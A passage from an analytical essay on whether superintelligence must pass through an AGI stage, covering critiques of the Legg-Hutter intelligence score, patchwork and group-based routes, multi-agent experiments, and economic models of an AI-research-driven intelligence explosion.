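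### Whether humans are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that humans aren't general in any meaningful way. They say evolution made us good at what we needed for survival, and we mistake that for being good at everything. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is bad at chess compared with the best computers, but seems good to us because the rest of us are so much worse. It's no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does.

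Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is what the Legg-Hutter score measures. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis and Musk think the human brain can do that, and Ruthenis takes a similar view when he compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness.

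Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither ability. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete. If it is, they say, our limited time, memory and attention still restrict us to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Hassabis and Musk are talking about what a brain could do with unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues about what it can do with the resources it has. The passage reading doesn't depend on which side is right. It requires only a broad range of tasks that people can do, and a machine that either matches people on that range or doesn't. Calling the range "general" or "specialised" doesn't change whether the machine matches them. Goldfeder and colleagues would say that the word still matters, because researchers who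 think humans are general will aim too low and try to imitate them. That may be good advice about what to build, but it has little bearing on whether AI will reach general intelligence before superintelligence.

Their case for specialisation is more relevant. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, the result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of learning energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. A system that concentrates on fewer tasks should do better at them, and they cite AlphaFold as an example. They think different systems should handle protein folding and laundry.

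If generality takes that much energy, developers might skip AGI and build superhuman specialists instead. But the energy argument is about infinitely many tasks, and AGI only has to cover the ones that typical humans can do. Human brains already do those tasks using little energy, so the energy required can't be prohibitive in principle. AGI also doesn't have to be the best at anything, so a system could still be an AGI even if a specialist beat it at every task. The argument works better as a point about incentives, since a company that wants proteins folded may have no reason to pay for anything else. Experiments are needed to find out how much training on one task harms performance on others. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one broad system might match the specialists by sending each task to a different part of itself.

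Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system might be unable to do most human tasks when first switched on, so it could be superhuman in their sense without being an AGI in the usual sense. But a learner that can come to exceed humans at *any* human task is about as general as anything proposed under the name of AGI, and they mostly object to the word "general".

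Still, judging a system by what it can learn to do, rather than by what it can already do, could change when AGI arrives. *Universal Intelligence* raises this issue by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but fails at many things an adult can do, so the answer depends on how much time we allow for learning. A system that can't manage a firm today but could learn to in a week is at or above human level only if we judge it by what it can learn.

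### Whether the Legg-Hutter score supplies a scale

The best attempt to defend a single scale uses the Legg-Hutter score. The score covers every computable environment, so nobody has to list domains, and a formula sets the weight of each environment. Genewein and colleagues base their continuum of intelligence on this score. They don't think the exact positions of AGI and superintelligence on that continuum matter, as long as the two are far apart.

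They think the score rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, but that an actual system's capabilities may be jagged compared with a human's, and that progress may be jagged too. Their expectations about AI systems are therefore similar to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, but they disagree about whether those capabilities have a meaningful total.

No program can compute the score, but this isn't the main difficulty, because a quantity can rank things even if nobody can measure it exactly. Some algorithms also approximate AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, and do so better with more computing power, although Genewein and colleagues say these algorithms are still impractical.

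The weights are a more serious problem. An environment counts for more if a short program can describe it, but the program's length depends on the programming language. Formally, it depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) we choose as the reference. This choice matters little when measuring the complexity of a text, because changing the machine shifts the result by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the intelligence score, which Hutter helped invent, has no such guarantee.

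In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. They choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. The first action then determines whether an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. Using constructions like this, they prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. They also prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

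This brings back the problem of Model X and Model Y. It also undermines the claim of a continuum. In the heaven-and-hell example, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, so an agent that improved from the bottom of the scale to the top would have to jump over that range.

Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their proofs are unnatural, so one could object that nobody would choose them. But they also report that attempts to define a natural one have failed. We could require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then we have to choose the standard machine. A sensible choice may well produce a sensible ranking, but we would be relying on our own judgment about what is sensible, as we would with any other set of weights.

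Even with a sensible choice, the score may not track the abilities we care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text. Describing a firm, with its staff, customers and competitors, presumably takes far more. So a system could go from hopeless to brilliant at managing firms with barely any change in its score, unless the improvement also helped it in very simple environments.

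A top score doesn't guarantee human-level skill at a given task either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI, unlike other agents, starts without much knowledge of our world. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival. A specialised algorithm might still win on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set gets broader.

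With the list of domains, we dropped the weights and just asked whether one agent was at least as good as another in every domain. Leike and Hutter show that this doesn't work for the set of all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards one of them for it and punishes the other. No agent is therefore at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, so even a superintelligence wouldn't beat a beginner by this test. The comparison is useful only if we restrict it to environments we care about, and Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest tasks of "current and future human interest". But that's a list of domains again, so we still have to choose one even if we use a score.

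### A worked example

Since the passage reading depends on a list of domains, it helps to see what happens on a very short one. Take the three abilities from before and suppose that AI reaches human level, and then a level far above it, in these years:

| Domain | Human level | Far above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | year 2 | year 5 |
| Software | year 3 | year 6 |
| Managing a firm | year 8 | year 9 |

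If these were all the domains there are, AGI would arrive in year 8, when the last of them reaches human level. Superintelligence would arrive in year 9, when the last of them is far above it. In general, if domain $i$ reaches human level at time $h_i$ and gets far above it at time $s_i$, then

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max_i h_i, \qquad T_{\text{ASI}} = \max_i s_i$$

The AGI stage is the difference between the two, which here is one year. Mathematics and software each took three years to go from human level to far above it, but this doesn't affect the result because both got there before the AGI stage began. Mathematics was already far above human level three years before the first AGI. So the first AGI would look nothing like a typical person, as Schneider and Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, but there would still be an AGI stage.

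Now suppose that AI's ability to manage a firm jumps from below human level to far above it in a single release in year 8. The best system then goes directly from a savant that can't run a firm to a superintelligence, so AGI and superintelligence arrive together and there is no AGI stage.

However, a jump in the last domain isn't enough by itself to eliminate the AGI stage. If software had risen far above human level only in year 11, the stage would still have lasted three years. For the stage to vanish, *every* domain has to be far above human level by the time the last one reaches human level. That would be hard to meet with a realistic list, which would have many more than three domains. But abilities that seem separate might depend on the same missing ability, such as learning from long experience, and might all jump together once AI has it.

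The length of the AGI stage in this example also depends heavily on the word "nearly". If the definitions of AGI and superintelligence each allowed one weak domain out of three, the same machines would reach AGI in year 3 and superintelligence in year 6, so the AGI stage would last three years instead of one.

In the original version of the example, a government that waited for AGI before acting would have one year before superintelligence. If it watched each domain separately, it would see mathematics go far beyond human level four years before superintelligence. But it might not recognize this as a warning, since calculators were superhuman at arithmetic for decades without superintelligence following.

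### What continuity guarantees

People sometimes defend the passage reading by saying that progress is continuous. The intermediate value theorem implies that an ability that moves continuously from below human level to above it must be at human level at some moment.

The argument still works when there are several abilities, but it proves less than people might expect. On a line, you can't get from one side of a point to the other without crossing it, but on a flat surface you can go around it. If we plot mathematics on one axis and management on the other, "exactly as good as a typical human at both" is a single point, and AI can miss it by getting good at mathematics first. So continuity gives us no reason to expect strict AGI.

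If a system has to reach the bar in every domain, every continuous path to superintelligence goes through AGI in the "at least" sense. When the last domain reaches human level, the system is at least at human level in all of them, but it isn't yet a superintelligence because that last domain is only at human level.

But the theorem says nothing about how long this takes. To get a minimum, we need to know how fast the last domain can improve. If it has to rise by $D$ points to get from human level to far above it, and can't gain more than $v$ points a year, then the AGI stage lasts at least

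$$\frac{D}{v} \text{ years}$$

On the scale used earlier, going from 100 to 200 takes at least a year if progress is limited to 100 points a year, and could take as little as a month if the limit is 1,200. Both paths are continuous, but only the slower one is likely to be much use as a warning.

Continuity is also a doubtful assumption. Developers release AI systems in versions, so the ability of the best available system stays the same between releases and jumps with each new one. If one version scores 20 at managing a firm and the next scores 200, nobody outside the developer sees a version that scores 100.

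## Superintelligence from groups of systems, or without AI

In the example of mathematics, software and management, one AI system had to reach human level in all three before it counted as an AGI. But three systems could each master one field and pass work to each other. Together they would cover all three fields, although each system would fail at two of them. If such a group kept improving, it might become superintelligent without any member ever becoming an AGI.

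### Comprehensive AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that researchers had wrongly modelled advanced AI on a mind, a single agent with goals of its own. In practice, research and development produces AI systems that perform tasks, which he calls providing services. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong define a service in his sense as an AI system that does a particular task and produces a limited result, with fixed limits on its time and resources. A translation service, for instance, takes a document, returns it in another language and stops, whereas an AGI agent would pursue open-ended goals for as long as it ran.

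A fixed catalogue of services would always lack something, but Drexler argues that services can also develop new ones, because AI development itself consists of tasks. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres and nobody sells any. One service could turn the request into a specification, another could gather training data, and others could train and test a model. The hospital would get a new, narrow product without any system having to rewrite itself. As developers automated more of this work, new services would appear faster, including better services for developing services, until they covered nearly every task.

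Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of" the "G" in AGI. He also reversed the usual order of events, since he thought the world would probably have superintelligent-level services of every kind before anyone built a powerful self-modifying agent.

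Drexler also argued that AGI agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. This is doubtful, because someone who wants a machine to make money or fight a war without supervision has a reason to prefer an agent. AI development since 2019 has also favoured broad models over narrow ones, and the same chatbot can translate, program and answer medical questions. This is less of a problem for his argument than it seems, because he allows for broad services and requires only that no single service has to be an AGI.

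### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, has since applied a similar idea to networks of AI agents. It proposes the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general ability may first appear in a network whose members all fall short of AGI. In the paper's example, an agent producing a financial report asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses trends, and then combines the results. The example shows how such a network would operate, though a single capable agent with the same tools could probably do the whole job today.

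The argument for expecting networks is mostly economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Developers also surround models with software that supplies tools and prescribes steps, which tends to make an agent better in one field and worse in others. Shared protocols let these specialised agents find and use each other. If connecting them remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later.

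Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator (the agent that assigns the work). A sudden change is a problem for the passage reading. An AGI stage disappears only if every domain is far above human level when the last one reaches human level, which seemed hard to achieve. But a network might already contain superhuman specialists in every domain and use them badly. A better orchestrator could then improve the whole network's performance at once.

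The orchestrator is also the weak point of the hypothesis. To divide up an unfamiliar problem and check that the answers fit together, it has to understand the problem fairly well, so it may hold much of the network's generality itself. Tomašev and colleagues reply that agents might do without an orchestrator and buy skills from each other in a market. Human markets work without anyone directing them, but the people in them are already general, so this is weak evidence that narrow systems could do the same.

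### What a group could add to its members

In the group pathway described by Genewein and colleagues, the members are already AGIs. They give several reasons why such a group could outperform a human organisation of the same size. A developer can copy a trained AI specialist with its memory intact, and copies of the same model can pool what they learn directly. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Specialisation would also free up resources for more members and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had had to grow or hunt his own food.

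Their bar for superintelligence shows roughly how large the group would have to be. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work. To match them in one year, a developer would need 100,000 expert-level copies working at human speed, or 1,000 copies working a hundred times faster. But this assumes that the work divides perfectly. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 years, and 5 of those years consist of steps that nobody can do in parallel. With $n$ equal workers, the project takes

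$$T(n) = 5 + \frac{95}{n} \text{ years}$$

Ten workers need 14.5 years, and a thousand need about 5.1. Adding more workers can't bring the time below five years, but faster workers could.

Copies may also be too similar to help each other much. Suppose each of five agents gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time if they are identical copies that always make the same mistakes. Human groups benefit from diversity as well as from working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies with different instructions can get the same benefit. They report that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that efficiency gains often come from parallel work instead.

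The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that current models can't form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group could get far beyond AGI even if this barrier kept each member near human level. That seems plausible for work that needs more workers, but it's unclear why a million copies could solve a problem that needs a new concept if no copy can form one.

### Experiments with groups of agents

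Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of agents does better than one agent. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the members work alone and the system combines their results.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work.
- In a decentralised team, the members talk to each other directly.
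- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets members talk to each other.

One study tested 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share a budget that a single agent could use alone.

The results depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. This is a relative gain, so it would raise a score from 30% to about 54%. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better at web browsing. But at planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Independent teams also amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, whose orchestrators caught some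 mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. If that pattern holds, teams of agents will add less as AI models improve. Their statistical model accounted for only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best kind of organisation for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it.

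Large groups may still be useful despite these results. A developer with a thousand times the computing power could run a much larger team without shrinking each member's share. The fair comparison would then be with a single agent given the whole of that larger budget, but Kim and colleagues did not set out to test teams of that size.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, including an online shop and a library system, and kept the model and instructions the same. They counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. As the number of agents increased, the total number of tokens kept rising, while tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Token counts don't measure quality, so the result doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications.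 A lower average may just mean that each agent has less to do.

The rise after eight agents fits a familiar problem with large teams. If everyone can talk to everyone else, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ possible connections, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for thirty-two. Sending every message through one coordinator would cut the 496 to 31. Wu and colleagues tested a similar structure that also allowed some direct contact. It was competitive with other frameworks on quality and used about as many tokens, but took longer.

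Both experiments used general-purpose language models as team members, so they provide little evidence about whether narrow systems could become general by working together, as Drexler's argument requires. They do show that developers can't count on a group becoming more capable as it grows.

### Networks that include people

People could supply whatever abilities a network of AI systems lacks. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this threatens to make patchwork AGI trivial, since a network that includes people can do anything people can do. They suggest looking at who is in charge, and would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. This is a reasonable test of who runs the network, but it doesn't show that AI has reached human level, because AI agents that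 have to hire people for their social judgment still lack that judgment themselves.

Schneider goes further and argues that people are becoming part of a "global brain". She expects at least one savant system or superintelligence to spread across the internet and link services such as search, email and maps. People who exchange information with it, even through a phone, would become nodes in the network. She thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI and human nodes already exist. She is less sure that any system is integrated enough yet, but in January 2025 she expected one within five to ten years.

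Savant systems are enough for her argument, so it could succeed without anything being superintelligent. Her point that nobody may be able to tell where such a network begins and ends matters more for the passage reading. One app can belong to several networks, and some of their parts may be secret. Observers can hardly test whether a system has reached human level if they don't know what it consists of.

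In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the stronger claim that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. He argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through perception and action, so a closed computer program could not improve itself to a superhuman level. If he is right, the causal reading is false, because people in the network could supply the general intelligence and no machine would have to be an AGI.

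Heylighen's premise doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an AI with cameras, robots and a laboratory would also interact with the world. He gives a good reason to think a superintelligence couldn't develop in isolation, but he would need a further argument to show that it must always include people.

### Whether a general group is an AGI

If AGI is defined by function, a network of AI services that can do everything a typical human can do is an AGI, even if no single service in it can. Similarly, a person has general intelligence even though the part of the brain that handles vision can't hold a conversation. Drexler takes this view of AI services, as the subtitle of his report shows: *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that AGI may be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

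Others may insist that an AGI has to be one system, such as a single trained model or agent. This has practical advantages, since one developer can test the system and switch it off. But it requires a rule to distinguish one system with many parts from many cooperating systems, and any such rule will have awkward cases. For example, if a company puts ten services behind one chat window, users will probably think of them as one system.

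These definitions affect the three readings differently. In the second column below, a group can count as both an AGI and a superintelligence, while in the third it can count as a superintelligence but not as an AGI.

| Reading | A group can be an AGI | An AGI must be one system |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional: every superintelligence is an AGI | True | False if a group of narrower systems can be superintelligent |
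| Passage: there must be a noticeable AGI stage | Uncertain, since the group might improve suddenly or unnoticed | False if such a group can get there before any single AGI exists |
| Causal: building superintelligence requires using or extending an AGI | Uncertain, since a better orchestrator might take the group past human level in one step | False if such a group can get there without any single AGI |

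The group route therefore refutes all three readings only if "AGI" has to be one system and "superintelligence" doesn't. It's hard to see why the two terms should be treated differently. If both have to be single systems, a group of services is neither, so it doesn't refute the definitional reading. It could still refute the causal reading by designing a single superintelligence.

If both words can apply to groups, the definitional reading also holds, but the passage reading becomes harder to defend. Imagine a network that needs ten services, each covering a different domain and each far above human level when its developers release it. The network isn't general until it gets the tenth service, which also makes it superintelligent, so it has no AGI stage. AlphaFold suggests that a specialized system can be superhuman in a well-defined domain, but a service for managing firms would more likely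 start out mediocre and improve. In that case, the network would have an AGI stage while that service caught up.

Even then, people might not notice a patchwork AGI, because Tomašev and colleagues note that it may have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, whether those groups routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, and whether agents form stable clusters that communicate heavily. A government that tested only individual models could find each one below human level even after the network had surpassed that level.

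### Routes that start from humans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also discusses routes to superintelligence that begin with people, including better organisations, brain emulation and biological enhancement. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl called corporations, democracies and religions already superintelligent because they have capabilities that no individual has. One of his examples is the Japanese practice of kaizen, in which factories gave workers selected information about the wider production process so that they could improve their own step.

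If Weyl is right, superintelligence appeared thousands of years before AI and did not require AGI. But this is a very broad use of the word. Corporations build aircraft that no individual could build, yet they aren't far better than individuals at virtually everything. They also don't meet the standard used by Genewein and colleagues, which requires surpassing anything a large group of human experts can do.

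Brain emulation is different because it would produce software from a detailed scan of a brain. Schneider thinks this may not be possible, and she doubts that the copy would be the same person or even conscious. Only the first doubt matters here, since the question is what the software could do. A faithful emulation of an ordinary person would be a strict AGI, the humanlike machine that she thinks AI developers have no reason to build.

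Emulation would therefore go through human level, but this AGI stage might last only until someone installed enough computers to run many fast copies. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A hundred such copies of an expert would do the 100,000 years of work in one year, as long as the work could be divided among them.

Biological enhancement might lead to superintelligence without AGI. Parents might select embryos for genes linked to higher intelligence, and the resulting people might eventually be more intelligent than anyone alive today. They would not count as a superintelligence in the sense used here, because they would not be AI, but they might be able to build one. Brain implants could conceivably have a similar effect, though Schneider expects surgery and medical regulation to slow their adoption.

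If any of these people could build a superintelligence unaided, superintelligence does not strictly require AGI. That would refute the causal reading as a claim about what is possible, but it would hardly affect forecasts. Children selected as embryos need about twenty years before they can do research, so this route would probably come first only if AI progress stalled for decades.

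## Whether a system that only does AI research could get there first

An AI that was superb at AI research but poor at most other things could find a way to superintelligence without AGI much sooner than a new generation of human researchers could. Suppose developers built a system as specialised as AlphaGo or AlphaFold, but for designing and training AI. It could design a better AI researcher than itself, and a few generations later one of its successors could design a superintelligence without anyone having needed an AGI.

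If a system that only does AI research could reach superintelligence first, the causal reading is false. This would require automated research to keep improving AI despite diminishing returns, and the improvements to extend to the many domains where the research system itself is weak. Economists have studied the first condition in some detail and the second much less.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the first condition in a 2025 report, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises. They ask what would happen if AI could handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new models, while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Their definition of such a system doesn't require it to be good at anything else. They expect that developers could soon run far more of these automated researchers than there are leading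 human ones.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers. That computing power could generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

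### The growth model

Even 20 million researchers might achieve little if good ideas became much harder to find. Let $A$ stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that developers can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let $E$ stand for research effort, the amount of research going on at a given time. In a model that is common in the economics of innovation, software efficiency grows at the rate

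$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is positive, the same effort brings slower growth as the software gets better. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work.

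While people do the research, a company has to keep hiring just to maintain the same rate of growth. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more researchers, so $E$ is proportional to $A$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth therefore speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Economists call $r$ the returns to research effort. When $\lambda = 1$, $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

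Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and the first doubling takes six months. With $r = 2$, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the growth rate rises with the square root of $A$, so each doubling takes about 0.71 of the time of the last. With $r = 0.5$, $\beta$ is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Small differences in $r$ add up to very large differences in time:

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
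|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | over 500 years |

With $r = 2$, the model implies infinitely many doublings in under 21 months. This can't be right, as Chan and colleagues say, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and chips can only run so fast. At some point $r$ must fall below 1, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

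### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, $r$ was about 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) collected such data for fields such as computer vision and linear programming, and measured effort by the number of people who had published on each subject. This measure is crude because a narrow definition of the subject leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

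*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, called the evidence on software inconclusive but found it plausible that $r$ is high enough for accelerating growth. Eth and Davidson put $r$ between 1 and 4. More estimates have followed, including those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also in 2025. The newest comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, who also compares the earlier ones:

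| Source | Based on | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the computing power needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

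Most of the central estimates of $r$ are a little above 1, which suggests acceleration, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1, so the opposite is still possible. The estimates may also be too high. Researchers had more computing power every year in the period that most of them cover, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have depended on the extra chips. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise $r$.

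Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which would make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is surprising if they duplicate any work. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. That is still fast, which suggests that $r$ and the obstacles outside the model matter more than the choice of $\lambda$.

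Davidson and Houlden guess that a software-driven explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They think it fairly unlikely (about 20%) that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

These estimates apply once AI does all of the research. Tadepalli models the stage before that, when AI can do a growing share of research tasks and people do the rest. He finds that AI has to take over new tasks and get cheaper to run, and that both have to happen fast enough. If AI doesn't take over new tasks, the people doing the remaining ones limit the pace of research. If running costs don't fall, developers have to spread the same computing power over more tasks as AI takes them over, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

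His estimate for the first requirement, taking over new tasks, is 3.45, which looks comfortably above the threshold of 1. His estimate for the second, efficiency, is the 1.07 in the table. When he repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs at random, both requirements are met in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. This is mildly encouraging for the research-only route, since it suggests that the range of research tasks AI can do may grow fast enough and that the hard part may be running enough AI researchers efficiently. However, he measures that range with software and research tasks of known length, so his result provides little evidence about tasks that are hard for reasons other than length.

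Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself today. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many test results. They calculate that each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since the first coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising lately.

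### Experiments need computing power

The growth model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a software-driven explosion by definition happens without additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

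If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and every idea needs one experiment, a million automated researchers could test no more ideas than a hundred could, though they might pick better ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain more generally that the objection works if researchers and computing power are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, but fails if researchers can make up for missing experiments with more thought.

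It is uncertain whether automated researchers could drive an intelligence explosion through software alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that they couldn't if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out, so his 49% covers only whether AI can replace human thinking in research.

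Training time also limits how quickly one generation can follow another, since a large run can last three months or more. Developers can partly get around this by improving an existing model after its initial training, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level sooner. But as the gap between generations shrinks, any fixed delay matters more.

These obstacles would also apply to an AGI doing AI research. They are reasons to expect slower progress from any automated research, but they don't make AGI any more necessary for superintelligence.

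### Gains that stay inside AI research

The second condition matters more for the causal reading. A system might double software efficiency ten times and still not produce anything that can run a firm.

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop that speeds up research runs only through the narrow capabilities, and the broad ones do not appear in the condition for acceleration. This supports the first half of the research-only argument, since the loop needs no general intelligence. But it also casts doubt on the second half, because a loop that does not need broad capabilities can run without producing them.

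In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capabilities accelerate too if better algorithms keep improving them as much as before. They fall behind if each gain in efficiency improves them less than the last, for example because training on practical tasks runs short of data. The team finds it plausible that progress would speed up in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming, while other areas lagged.

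They also expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, which could bring growth spurts that then stop. Suppose training has two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second step came to need no computing power, the total would fall only from 100 units to 50. Efficiency could at most double until AI learned to improve the first step.

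In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a more dramatic result from a model of several research sectors. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years once AI does all software research. But they also assume that AI automates 5% of the work in other sectors, and they include the extra money that a richer economy spends on research. Those assumptions are modest, but because of them the simulation doesn't show what a system confined to AI research could do.

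### Reed's argument that skills need practice

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence across all domains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed thinks that an isolated data centre of automated researchers would produce systems that scored better and better on tests but did badly in the outside world.

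Reed's first premise is that AI gets good at the things it practises. Developers now rely heavily on practice tasks that a computer can score. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes these tasks, where one engineer spends about a week building a task to fix one weakness in a model. He suggests that developers wouldn't have to fix weaknesses one at a time if a single general ability were growing inside these systems.

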